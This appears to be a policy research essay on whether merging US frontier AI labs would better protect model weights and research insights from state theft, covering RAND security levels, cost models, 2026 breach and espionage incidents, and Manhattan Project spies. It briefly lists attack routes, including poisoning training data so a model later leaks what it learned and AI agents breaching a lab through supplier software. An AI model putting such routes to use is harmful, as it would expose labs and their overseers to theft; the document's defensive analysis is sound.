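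Another commenter thought that Forethought should have compared projects at the same level of capability, not on the same date. A merged project might attract more thieves on a given date, but only because it had progressed faster and so had a better model. At the same level of capability, the commenter argued, the weights should be equally tempting with or without a merger, and the merged project should guard them better. A merger would therefore make theft less likely, and any harm from reaching dangerous capabilities sooner should be counted separately.

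Forethought doubted that the temptation would be equal even then. If the American government put everything into one project, China would have more reason to believe that AGI was decisive and that the United States meant to use it to dominate. The commenter found this plausible but objected to the word "incentive", since the model would be worth no more than before, and Forethought changed it to "motivation". Both agreed that a merger meant to make AI safe might provoke China less than one meant to beat China, although Forethought thought the second kind much more likely.

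If announcing a merger would provoke China, a government could reduce the danger by securing the labs before merging them. But a crash programme to secure every leading lab would be hard to hide, and Chinese intelligence might draw the same conclusion from it as from the announcement.

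## Whether one project is cheaper to defend than several

The contest model assumed that a merged project's defences would equal the three labs' defences added together. A merged project might do better than that, because the three labs each pay for some kinds of protection that it would need to buy only once. How much a merger would save depends on whether security costs rise with the number of projects or with the number of people, buildings and suppliers to protect.

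### What a merger would save

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), drafted with help from security staff at several leading labs, sets out the slowest preparations a lab would have to make to defend against the most capable states. Each project would need its own isolated network, its own team watching for disloyal insiders and its own list of approved software, and would have to test all the code that runs near the weights. That testing could be a huge job, because leading labs' codebases can run to billions of lines, according to *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* by Nevo, who helped devise RAND's scale of security levels. A merged project could do all of this once.

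Other security costs grow with the size of the project. Under the draft standard, an employer gives every job one of five sensitivity levels, repeats background checks every 13 to 18 months, and keeps two authorised people in the most secure areas at all times. Suppliers must pass the security requirements on to their own suppliers.

The cost of secure data centres mostly grows with the number of sites. The standard keeps weights in isolated "enclaves", each inside a single facility, so a project that uses protected models at four sites needs four enclaves. If a merged project kept all three labs' data centres running, it would have as many buildings to shield and guard as before. It would save money only if it trained fewer models and kept them in fewer places. Nevo thinks full-scale data centres at the highest security level would cost tens of billions of dollars.

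Some security work needs to be done only once for the whole industry, whether or not labs merge. Chip designers need years to build security features into a chip, and must do so before it is manufactured, but every lab that buys the chip then gets them. Labs can also share designs for secure facilities. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a facility for running trained models, which RAND believes could be built now with proven technology. Its fixed software and very limited outside connections would make it suitable for only some uses.

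| Security cost | What it mainly grows with | What a merger would save |
|---|---|---|
| Chip features, secure building designs, intelligence about foreign hackers | Almost nothing, if labs share the results | Little |
| Software testing, insider-threat team, isolated network | Number of projects | A lot |
| Vetting and monitoring | Number of people with access | Nothing, unless the staff shrinks |
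| Shielded buildings and guards | Number of sites | Nothing, unless sites close |
| Supplier checks | Number of suppliers | Some, where the labs use the same firms |

A merger could also bring growth that cancels the savings. Forethought points out that a sufficiently large project could have more attack surface than several small ones. Rose Hadshar, one of the note's two authors, later gave an example in which the government merges three labs of 100 employees each and adds resources to beat China, so the new project has 1,000 staff instead of 300. Suppose each project has a fixed security cost *F*, and each employee costs *v* to vet and monitor. The separate labs pay 3*F* + 300*v* and the merged project pays *F* + 1,000*v*, so the merger saves money only if *F* is more than 350*v*.

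A commenter objected that a fair comparison would hold the labs' total resources constant. In that case the merged project should have less to defend, for instance because it would need to check one set of software libraries instead of three slightly different ones. The objection and the claim it disputed concerned different kinds of merger. Aschenbrenner's small core team at a single site would probably have less attack surface than today's labs, while a crash programme that hired everyone it could find might have more.

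### Scarce experts and help from the state

The best reason to expect a merged project to be safer is that good security people are scarce. Three projects could each pay for guards, but they could not quickly build three teams that know how to stop a leading intelligence service. Schneier (2010) makes this point about ordinary computer networks in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, writing that one operating system locked down by experts is far more secure than two set up by less expert administrators.

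Companies also lack some of the state's powers. Thiergart and colleagues base their vetting on a version of the US government's disclosure form, but private employers can check the answers only against sources they may lawfully use. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough at this level. When Anthropic (2026) rewrote its safety policy in February, it had come to think that the strongest safeguards might be impossible without collective action, and it cited RAND's view that SL5 would probably require help from the national security community.

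The government could help defend several labs, but each additional lab would take more of its experts' time. Nevo wants the National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA to attack strategically important AI systems in quarterly exercises, using secret software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' credentials. Five projects would need twenty exercises a year, compared with four for a single project, and the agencies would also have to reveal some of their best methods to the staff of five companies.

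Even well-known critics of relying on one system accept part of the argument that a single project is cheaper to defend. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) warned in *CyberInsecurity* that Microsoft's dominance made the world's computers easier to attack. But they also wrote that a society with enough trained people can protect unique and valuable targets by concentrating its forces around them, and a merged AI project would be such a target.

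### A thief needs only one copy

If several projects hold equivalent models, a thief can choose the easiest one to rob. In the earlier example, three labs each had an independent 20 percent risk of being robbed, so the risk that at least one would be robbed was 49 percent. For *n* projects that each have an independent risk *p*, the formula is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which gives 36 percent for two such labs and 67 percent for five.

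The risks may not be independent. Labs buy the same chips and use much of the same open-source software, so one shared flaw could let a thief into all of them. If the three labs were always breached together, the chance of a theft would be 20 percent, the same as for one lab. To make theft less likely, a merged project would then have to get its own risk below 20 percent, rather than below 49 percent as it would if the risks were independent. If roughly half of each lab's risk comes from shared flaws, the threshold is about 37 percent.

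Labs are also unlikely to be equally secure. Three labs with independent risks of 5, 10 and 40 percent have the same combined risk as before, about 49 percent. Making the most secure lab perfectly secure would lower this only to 46 percent, while halving the risk at the least secure would lower it to 32 percent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some developers had committed to protecting their weights from criminal gangs and insiders, while others had made no public security commitments. When Nevo reviewed the leading labs' plans, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 protection for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI had not committed to any particular level for models with similar risks.

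This argument is weaker if the least secure lab is also behind the others, because a thief would get an inferior model from it. It is stronger for training methods, because an employee of any lab that uses them can reveal them.

One critic of Forethought's note thought that several projects would always be far less secure than one, because attackers could target the least secure. Hadshar replied that each project only has to be secure enough, even if a merged project could be more secure. She expected that the US government could provide SL4 protection, and perhaps SL5, to between two and five projects. She did not explain how she arrived at those numbers, and "secure enough" could be a demanding standard. To keep the combined risk below 10 percent, each of three labs would need a risk of at most 3.5 percent, and each of five at most 2.1 percent. According to the expert Aschenbrenner cited,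 getting the risk below 10 percent would be hard even at one lab.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) treats security against superpowers as implausible and instead proposes keeping model weights away from well-funded terrorists and from insiders who would publish them on principle. Several labs could more plausibly meet this easier standard, which would make merging them less useful.

The same critic argued that more projects would mean more people who could talk or spy, but this is true only if the total number of people rises. If each employee has a 1 in 5,000 chance of passing secrets to a foreign power, the chance that at least one does is about 6 percent among Hadshar's 300 staff and 18 percent among her 1,000. Not all of these staff would have access to the weights. The draft standard also requires two people to approve critical operations on a protected model, so a lone spy would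 need to deceive or recruit a colleague.

### Why the least careful lab sets the level

Economists have studied similar problems since Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) pointed out that a shared benefit can depend on the smallest or largest contribution instead of the total. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies this to computer security and illustrates it with a walled city. The city is only as safe as the lowest part of its wall if attackers can choose where to climb, but if it has several walls, one inside another, its safety depends on the highest one.

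Varian shows that when everyone's safety depends on the least careful party, the party with the least to gain from safety, relative to its cost, determines how safe everyone is. Suppose that two labs hold equivalent models and a thief robs whichever is less secure. Each unit of effort costs 1 and cuts the chance of a theft by about 63 percent (effort *x* leaves a chance of e^(−*x*)). A lab that would lose 100 from a theft wants to reduce the chance to 1 percent, the point at which a little more effort would cost as much as it saved. A lab that would lose 20 stops at 5 percent. The more careful lab then has no reason to go below 5 percent either, because the thief would rob the other one. To minimize their combined losses and costs, both labs would have to reduce the chance to 1.7 percent.

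Adding labs does not necessarily weaken security. Varian finds that if all participants have the same costs and benefits, their individual choices produce the best result, however many participants there are. But when their costs differ, each newcomer may be the one least willing to spend on security, so security tends to fall as the group grows.

He also shows that a negligence rule could solve the problem. Under this rule, a robbed lab compensates the other only if it failed to take a required level of care. If a court or regulator sets that level correctly, each lab does best to meet it as long as the other does, and in this example the risk falls to 1.7 percent. Requiring full compensation regardless of care would not work, because a lab that is sure of being compensated has no reason to protect itself.

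A merger could do better still. The merged project would bear the whole loss of 120 and need only one set of defenses, so it would reduce the risk to 0.8 percent while spending about 40 percent less than the two regulated labs. But this assumes that the merged project costs no more to protect than one lab. If each unit of protection cost twice as much because the project was twice the size, it would reduce the risk only to 1.7 percent and spend as much as the regulated labs. The model leaves out any extra effort by the thief and any harm to people outside the labs.

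People may free ride less than the theory suggests. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, expected the least free riding when the smallest contribution decides the outcome, and their experiments strongly confirmed this. Their participants contributed in sequence, but labs usually cannot see much of each other's security, so they might need outside audits with shared results to get the same effect.

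Every lab can use the best security design that any lab produces, so free riding should be at its worst in security research, with each lab waiting for another to pay. A merged project would have no other lab to wait for, but the government could also address the problem without a merger by funding the research and giving the results to every lab.

### Common standards without a merger

The US government already imposes common security rules on companies that remain competitors. Under the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), contractors that handle certain sensitive information must reach a specified security level to win a contract. The department expects the rules to affect more than 337,000 contractors and subcontractors, nearly 230,000 of them small, according to Faegre Drinker's *Department of Defense Publishes Final Rule to Implement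 and Enforce Cybersecurity Standards*.

The National Law Review estimates that proving compliance at the programme's lowest level costs about $4,000 for larger firms and $6,000 for small ones, not counting the protections themselves. For the top level, DefenseScoop reported that the proposed rule would have officials assess, every three years, each information system that handles the protected data. A merged AI project that kept three labs' systems running would save little on checks of this kind.

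This precedent suggests, however, that security requirements could take years to introduce. The Department of Defense published an interim rule in September 2020, but the final contract rule took effect only in November 2025 (Department of Defense, 2025). A rule for a handful of AI labs should take less time than one for hundreds of thousands of contractors, but it would have to be much stricter because the existing programme protects unclassified information.

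Regulators do not yet have a finished standard to impose. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that existing standards cover checkpoints too thinly. Checkpoints are the copies of a model that a lab saves during training, and a thief could steal them. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft from the US standards agency, analyses the threats and gaps but makes only basic recommendations. Thiergart and colleagues' standard is a first draft, and they admit that nobody can yet reliably detect malicious material hidden in training data.

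Rival labs are already working together on some of this. The draft standard came from a task force with about 100 technical participants, including security engineers from the labs, government specialists and data-centre operators. The aim is for labs to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, by 2028 or 2029. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* predicts that, on the present course, AI will probably be able to automate AI research before any lab reaches that level.

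Some proposals for protecting the labs do not require them to merge. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, agrees with supporters of a merger that no company can defend itself alone, but proposes designating AI as critical infrastructure, sharing information about threats and funding joint security research. Nevo wants intelligence agencies to collect information on threats to AI systems and share it with companies, and he wants the government to help screen the companies' staff. He also wants the government to own the most secure data centres and run them in partnership with industry, much as it runs the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

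Securing data centres early may matter more than merging projects. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* says that building security into a data centre from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and that the centres now being built are not on track to withstand advanced state attacks. A single project created in 2028 would inherit those centres.

### The cost of uniformity

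A merged project might run on one network with one set of approved software, so a single flaw could expose everything that the labs used to keep apart. Geer and colleagues made the best-known version of this argument in 2003, when Windows had 94 percent of the US market for consumer operating systems. Worms such as Slammer spread quickly because almost every computer they reached had the same vulnerabilities. Spare computers did not help if they had those vulnerabilities too, so Geer and colleagues wanted people to use a mix of systems.

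The argument against computing monocultures fits AI labs less well than it fits home computers. In *Monoculture*, a pair of short articles by Geer and Aucsmith (2003), Geer distinguishes attacks that spread between identical machines from attacks on unique assets, such as an airport's radar. He writes that owners can already protect unique assets if they will pay for layered defences and duplicates. Duplicates keep a radar service running, but each extra copy of a model's weights gives thieves another target. Aucsmith replies that variety is expensive, and that airlines standardise their fleets even though one design fault could ground every plane.

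Schneier, who helped write the 2003 paper, later concluded that it underestimated this cost. He also thought that two systems give little more protection than one, because real diversity requires hundreds of varieties. A mixed network can even be less secure, because an attacker can exploit a weakness in any of its parts. Three labs with different security systems have the same problem if a thief needs only one copy.

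Separate projects are much safer if the attacker has to defeat all of them. Someone who wants to destroy America's frontier AI, or control all of it, must succeed at every lab. If three labs each have an independent 20 percent chance of falling to an attack, the chance that all three fall is 0.2³, or 0.8 percent. To match that, a merged project would have to be 25 times less likely to fall than a single lab. This advantage disappears if the labs share a flaw that lets an attacker into all of them. Common standards and shared data centres could therefore make the labs less useful as backups for one another, even while making each one harder to steal from.

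A single project can also build some variety into its defences. The standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires links between sites to pass through two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, so that an eavesdropper has to break both. If each device had an independent 10 percent chance of containing a usable flaw, the chance that both did would be 1 percent. If two labs each relied on a different one of these devices, the chance that at least one lab was exposed would be 19 percent. The standard also calls for a variety of suppliers for critical parts, or other precautions where there are too few suppliers.

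## What it takes to keep out a leading intelligence service

How many AI projects a state could protect depends on how hard good protection is to build. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) introduced the scale from SL1 to SL5 and set out what it would take to stop attackers of different strengths. RAND's researchers interviewed about 30 specialists from government, the security industry and the AI companies.

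### Attackers, routes and levels

| Security level | Attackers it should stop | People and time | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | 1 person, several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers trying their luck | 1 person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs, and insiders acting alone | 10 people, several months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year | $10 million |
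| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion |

These are rough upper limits, and an insider has far less money than a gang but much better access. The most capable states can run more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to stop, but only a handful of the kind SL5 is meant to stop. A lab with SL4 protection could therefore go from fairly safe to badly exposed only because a foreign government made it a higher priority.

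RAND lists 38 routes to a model's weights. Hackers can exploit software flaws, steal passwords, break the login system or find a way around it. They can attack the AI software itself, or tamper with code and equipment before the lab receives them. Spies can bribe, blackmail or plant employees, tap communications, and pick up signals that computers leak through their power use or radio emissions. Physical attacks range from an intruder hiding a small device to a military takeover, which would be seizure as well as theft. Attackers have used the vast majority of these routes against real organisations.

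The specialists estimated each attacker's chance of success against an ordinary technology company. They gave a criminal gang at most a 20 percent chance of getting a spy hired, a standard state operation 40 to 60 percent, and a top-priority one more than 80 percent. They gave even a gang a 60 to 80 percent chance of succeeding with bribery. A lab cannot make up for weak vetting with better software, because an attacker can choose to go through its staff instead.

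RAND describes systems at SL1 to SL4 as "likely" to stop the attackers each level is meant to stop, but says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations. The specialists disagreed widely about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out anybody, while others thought no system would seriously hinder a top-priority operation. In 2024, RAND thought nobody could yet reach SL5.

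### What SL5 would require

At SL5, a lab would train its models on a network with no connection to the outside world. RAND would let at most 50 gigabytes leave that network each month, by any means. A large model's weights fill several terabytes, so stealing a five-terabyte file within this limit would take more than eight years. Some of the specialists considered output limits extremely useful, but others thought them ineffective and too damaging to legitimate work.

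A model sold over the internet cannot be completely isolated. For such models, RAND proposed hardware modules that could run a model but could not release its weights, much like the devices that guard encryption keys. RAND knew of no working example in 2024. Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, explained the difficulty to Tschirhart and Stockton for *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). Decades of trial and error have shown that a key can sign 100 million messages without being exposed, but nobody had a reliable way to ensure that users could not extract the weights of an AI system put online.

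The buildings would resemble the sealed facilities where US officials handle highly classified intelligence, with thick concrete walls, armed guards and a ban on phones and fitness trackers. Nevo expects a national AI project to need more protection than most of these facilities have. Under RAND's plan, inspectors would search the machines about once a week for drill holes, swapped cables and hidden devices.

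The lab would write its own software or get it from an exceptionally trustworthy source. It would buy hardware only from thoroughly vetted suppliers, perhaps on a short list drawn up by the government's security agencies. Even at SL4, it would have to audit the code inside its equipment. RAND singled out network cards and graphics processors as especially large gaps, and most AI models run on graphics processors.

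RAND also asks for eight independent layers of defence, compared with four at SL4 and two at SL3. Each layer should hold even if all the others fail. If an attacker had an even chance of beating each layer, they would have about a 6 percent chance of getting through four layers and a 0.4 percent chance of getting through eight. Real layers are unlikely to be that independent, because a trusted employee may already be past several of them.

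Vetting might be the slowest part. RAND wants people with direct access to the weights to be screened in a programme like the one for American nuclear weapons staff. Tschirhart and Stockton note that a standard government background check can take months or years, and that by some measures nearly half of top AI researchers are originally from China. Many of them might never pass. In her talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who was then leading the early work on the SL5 standard, called the US clearance process too slow for the industry and wanted a new system that would let labs keep their many foreign staff.

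The specialists also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted to cut the number to a few dozen at most, while others thought this unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND's compromise is to let researchers use a model without being able to copy it, through a narrow software interface that never shows them the whole file. This is why Nevo says that most staff need not work under SL5 conditions. Only the small groups whose work requires direct access to a frontier model's full weights would have to work at the sealed site.

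If he is right, SL5 would do less harm to recruitment than people fear. The policy researcher Dean Ball told Tschirhart and Stockton that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would work for a startup instead. A merged project would face less of this risk if it left no other frontier lab in the West, though its engineers could still go abroad or leave the field.

### Why know-how is harder to contain than a file

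Nevo's reassurance applies to weights. He and several RAND colleagues applied the same method to algorithmic insights, with much less comforting results. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) draws on consultations with 20 experts and lists 44 routes an attacker could take, six of them new. The additions include former employees, people who draw out secrets in conversation, glances at a colleague's screen, and surveillance from inside or outside the building. An attacker might also doctor training data so that a model later reveals what it has learned.

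A limit of 50 gigabytes a month does not stop someone from stealing an idea. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong connection between an insight's value and how easily a lab can defend it. Participants in their workshop thought that the attention mechanism, the idea behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Even amateurs can steal ideas by exploiting exposed passwords or badly configured systems.

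The main defence is to divide the research into compartments, so that no single person can give everything away. At the second of RAND's five security levels for protecting insights, teams have an informal practice of sharing sensitive work only with people who need it. The third level adds formal lists of who may know what, and the fourth separates the compartments with encryption. At the fifth, nobody may work in more than one of the most secret compartments or take protected insights home to work on, and staff might have to live on site and accept limits on travel.

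These rules would restrict ordinary researchers, because they are the ones with the ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore expect that protecting insights would conflict with productivity more sharply than protecting weights would. They think a lab might reasonably protect its weights at the fourth level and its insights only at the second, but the lab would then be accepting that a capable intelligence service could learn its methods.

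Compartments would also undo one of the main benefits of a merger. Labs would merge partly to pool their ideas, but a project with the strictest protection for insights would have to stop many of its researchers from sharing them with each other. Without compartments, though, a spy who could have learned only one lab's methods before the merger could learn those of all three.

### Where developers stand in 2026

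Early assessments of the labs' security were gloomy. Jeffrey Ladish, who had worked on security at Anthropic, guessed in a February 2024 talk that most labs were somewhere between SL2 and SL3. In the written version, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, he wrote that reaching SL5 might take five years of research and about a third of an AI company's budget. In May 2025, Thiergart similarly thought that most frontier labs were just finishing SL2, that a few might be starting on parts of SL4, and that some were well behind.

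The assessments that Mehta reported in 2026 still placed OpenAI and Anthropic below SL3. These judgements come from different people with different evidence, so they cannot show small improvements, but they give no sign that the labs are moving up the security levels quickly.

Engineers now know more about how to build the upper security levels. In 2025 Thiergart still listed it as an open question whether a lab could run models for users at all under SL5. RAND's 2026 design for a highly secure data centre suggests this may be possible for some uses. Thiergart's task force has also published its draft standard.

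The labs' systems are also changing quickly. Anthropic reports that Claude, its AI model, writes about 80 percent of the code that goes into its codebase, and that its engineers each ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. It acknowledges that its security team has to defend a rapidly expanding attack surface. RAND's plan for SL4 would instead shrink the critical systems until people could check them thoroughly, often by hand. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also warn that an AI coding assistant with access to a whole codebase might leak insights by showing employees material from compartments they are not allowed to enter.

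In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its core promise not to release models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance, according to the security newsletter Resilient Cyber's *Week of March 2, 2026* (2026). The company now publishes targets and grades its own progress, with review by outside experts. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that nobody would benefit if Anthropic stopped training while competitors forged ahead. A merged Western project could make that argument only about China.

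In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. Yildirim (2026), in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*, reports that the agents exploited flaws in other companies' business software. Anthropic said Cathedral had first tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. It confirmed that the researchers had entered some of its sales, personnel and IT systems, but said they had not reached model weights, source code or users' conversations.

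A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), adds that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic cut off access the same day. It also quotes Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the coding company Cognition, who reviewed Cathedral's report. He thought the problem was serious and that Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better, although every company struggles with this.

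Both sides had an interest in how the incident was reported. Cathedral sells security tools, and one of its founders reportedly took part in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Anthropic had its reputation to protect, and accused Cathedral of exaggerating and of breaking the rules of its testing programme. The incident is mildly reassuring about the security of the weights but less so about that of insights, because the researchers could read internal messages in which staff discussed advanced models. Nobody has said whether those messages contained useful methods.

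The way in was also familiar. RAND's SL3 already requires any supplier that could reach sensitive material to be as secure as the lab itself, yet the outsiders who used Anthropic's restricted Mythos model in April got in with help from a contractor's employee, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. Cathedral's speed matters too, because RAND measured attackers by how many people they had and how many months they spent. AI agents may let a small group do what RAND assumed would take a much larger one.

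In another case that month, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October and accused the engineer of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, as TechSpot reported in *OpenAI employee arrested*. The engineer pleaded not guilty, according to a November report by the Chinese news site Ifeng. Yildirim writes that the engineer, a Saudi national, was allegedly in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, and that the FBI is looking into possible espionage for the Saudi government. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights. A recording device would not help anyone steal weights, but it could record people explaining a method. If the accusation is true, labs also have to worry about states with much smaller intelligence services than China's.

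On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment and that no incident had prompted it. Ladish had worried that a lab that spent heavily on security would fall behind less careful rivals, and Anthropic has now accepted a little of that disadvantage. Six weeks is long enough to tighten suppliers' access, but much too short to build a sealed data centre or vet a workforce.

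### How many projects a state could help

Thiergart shares RAND's view that labs will need the state's help to reach SL5, and they might also need it to protect insights at SL4. Judging by RAND's figures, several labs could reach SL4. Each would need a security team of about 100, including at least ten people with practical experience of state-level hacking. Five labs would need at least 50 such people, which does not seem too many for a country with large intelligence agencies. Hadshar's guess that the government could protect two to five projects is therefore plausible at SL4. It is more doubtful at SL5, where each project would also need sealed sites, staff with security clearances and its own protection against foreign agents.

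State help also depends on good relations between the lab and the state. In June 2026, parts of the National Security Agency lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 during a supply-chain dispute (DiMolfetta, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*, 2026). If several labs hold similar models, a dispute that reduces one lab's protection gives thieves an easier target. A government project would avoid such disputes but would be exposed to the government's own mistakes. Ladish recalls that Chinese hackers stole 22 million records from the US personnel agency, including the kind of private information that people disclose to get a security clearance.

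### Merging during a crisis

A government that waited for an emergency before merging the labs would probably have nowhere to put them that met SL5, the highest security level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that sealed facilities, official accreditation, cleared staff and separate supply chains can take years to arrange. They advise any organisation that might need SL5 to start planning now.

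The merger itself would create openings for theft. Engineers might copy weights to new machines, and RAND lists extra, less secure copies as one way weights could be stolen. Engineers would also have to connect networks built to different standards, so a flaw in one lab's systems could expose the others. Spies already working at one lab might gain access to the rest, and employees who refused to join would leave with valuable knowledge.

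Suppose, with invented numbers, that the separate labs would have an average of 0.2 thefts a year in total, and that the merged project would have 0.1 a year once it was established. If the rate rose to 0.3 during a two-year move, the move would cause 0.2 extra thefts. Offsetting them would take another two years, so the merger would reduce the total number of thefts only after its fourth year. A government that expected dangerous models sooner than that would do better to improve security at the existing labs.

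Careful planning could shorten this period. The government could build the secure site first, and the project could train its next model there instead of moving the old ones, which would soon be out of date. The project could also postpone that run until the site was ready, much as Anthropic has delayed its own run to improve security.

The researchers' knowledge would be harder to protect, because they would bring it with them on the first day, before anyone had finished vetting them. The project could keep each lab's staff in separate compartments until the vetting was done, but it would then operate as three labs under one owner for a year or more. Authority over frontier AI would therefore be concentrated well before the project gained most of the security benefits.

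## What spies and insiders took from earlier secret programmes

The United States has once before gathered scarce experts into one secret project faster than anybody could vet them. The Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak in 1944, and turnover was so high that about half a million had worked on it by the end of the war. Its sites were in remote places, behind barbed wire and checkpoints that military police guarded day and night, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014). Tschirhart and Stockton write that scientists at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, could discuss their work only with their closest colleagues and had to report any contact with people outside their usual circle. Even so, Soviet intelligence had a detailed description of the plutonium bomb by June 1945, a month before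 the first test.

### Who the spies were

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who had fled from the Nazis to Britain, did the most damage. He worked in New York on gaseous diffusion, a way of enriching uranium for bombs, and from August 1944 in the theoretical division at Los Alamos. *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a report by the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, found that he had access to everything about both areas of work. He passed on data about gaseous diffusion, the design of the plutonium bomb (which uses explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium until it detonates), and early ideas for a hydrogen bomb.

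Fuchs had been a communist since his student days, and he approached Soviet intelligence himself. *Why spy?* (Wellerstein, 2015) attributes his spying entirely to ideology. Fuchs later said he had divided his mind into two compartments, one for his friendships and one for his secret work. He was known for following security rules scrupulously, so his colleagues were astonished when he confessed in 1950.

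Theodore Hall was the youngest scientist at Los Alamos. In October 1944, within days of his nineteenth birthday, he visited the Communist Party's office in New York. He soon gave a Soviet contact a report on the laboratory's scientists and the basic science of the plutonium bomb, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Espionage* (2014). He said he did it because an American monopoly on the bomb would be dangerous. Wellerstein suspects that Hall partly made up this reason later and that ego played a role, though Soviet intelligence notes from the time record him saying something similar.

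David Greenglass was an army sergeant and machinist who helped make moulds for the bomb's explosive charges. Under the rule that people should know only what their jobs required, he did not know that he was working on an atomic bomb until his wife told him. She had heard it from the Soviet network that wanted to recruit him.

Julius Rosenberg recruited his brother-in-law Greenglass, who had communist sympathies and accepted $850. Greenglass supplied a crude sketch of the bomb, twelve pages of notes and a list of colleagues who might also be willing to spy. But he could not provide a formula used in designing the explosive charges when a Soviet official asked for it. The official in charge of his courier later decided that another visit was not worth the trouble. An insider who understood the material he saw could steal much more.

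### Why the project's security failed

Wellerstein writes that security officers listened to telephone calls and read the mail but did not catch a single spy at Los Alamos. Elsewhere, the FBI and army intelligence did identify Clarence Hiskey, a chemist on the project, as a Soviet source, according to Klehr and Haynes in *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*.

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy reported that the army vetted the project's staff during the war and that the FBI had no responsibility for vetting them until 1947, although Tschirhart and Stockton say that the FBI rigorously checked everyone who worked on the project. The army made no inquiries about Fuchs, because Britain had certified that he was trustworthy and the Americans accepted the word of a sovereign ally. A merged AI project would run the same risk if it accepted each lab's existing vetting, or if allied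 governments sent their own staff.

The army also had to hide the whole project from Germany and Japan, which left less effort for screening the few hundred people who could have helped the Soviet Union most. The committee estimated that about 200,000 people had taken part in the American, British and Canadian work. It named four who had betrayed the work, all among those few hundred. One was Bruno Pontecorvo, who took his knowledge to the Soviet Union when he fled there in 1950, although nobody had proved that he spied before then.

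If 400 people held such positions, four betrayers would be one in 100, compared with the one in 5,000 supposed in the earlier example of a merged AI lab. At one in 100, a project with 300 people in such positions would have a 95 percent chance of employing at least one spy. That rate is probably too high for an AI project today, because communism had an unusually strong following among scientists in the 1940s and the Soviet Union was a wartime ally. On the other hand, the committee's list left out Hall and others whom investigators identified later.

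### How much time the theft saved

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Most estimates say that spying brought the date forward by one to three years:

- Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said in November 1950 that Fuchs had saved the Soviet Union between one and two years, as the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* records.
- The Joint Committee put the combined saving from its four betrayers at 18 months or more.
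- The historian David Holloway, in his book *Stalin and the Bomb*, thought that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any stolen information, which implies a saving of two to three years.

Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes a similar forecast from 1946, before anyone in the West knew about Fuchs. The forecast was that the Soviet Union would need about five years to build a bomb, which would have meant 1951. But forecasts varied widely. Arthur Compton, a physicist who had helped run the Manhattan Project, said in 1948 that he would not be surprised if the Soviet Union had no bomb before 1970.

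Any estimate has to allow for the other things that held the Soviet project back. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), Holloway explains that in August 1945 the Soviet leaders did not know where they would get uranium. Soviet scientists sent to Germany that year had found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a town there. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, estimated that the find saved a year in building the first experimental reactor, about the same as the lower estimates of the time Fuchs saved. Kurchatov planned to have a bomb in 1947, but his team had trouble producing plutonium and had to shut a reactor down for a year.

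The Soviet Union had the American design for four years before it could test a copy. The stolen design saved little time if Soviet scientists could have designed their own plutonium bomb in those years. Otherwise, they would have needed highly enriched uranium for a simpler type of bomb, and they had none until 1951, so the design saved them about two years. Fuchs's data on enriching uranium by gaseous diffusion is very unlikely to have sped up the 1949 test, because that bomb used plutonium, but the data may have helped with later bombs.

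Soviet scientists also did not trust what the spies sent and did all the work again independently, so Wellerstein thinks it is hard to say how much time or effort the spies saved them. The historian John Earl Haynes is more confident. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spies*, he says that the Soviet Union avoided the Americans' dead ends and so needed only a fraction of the money, time and manpower.

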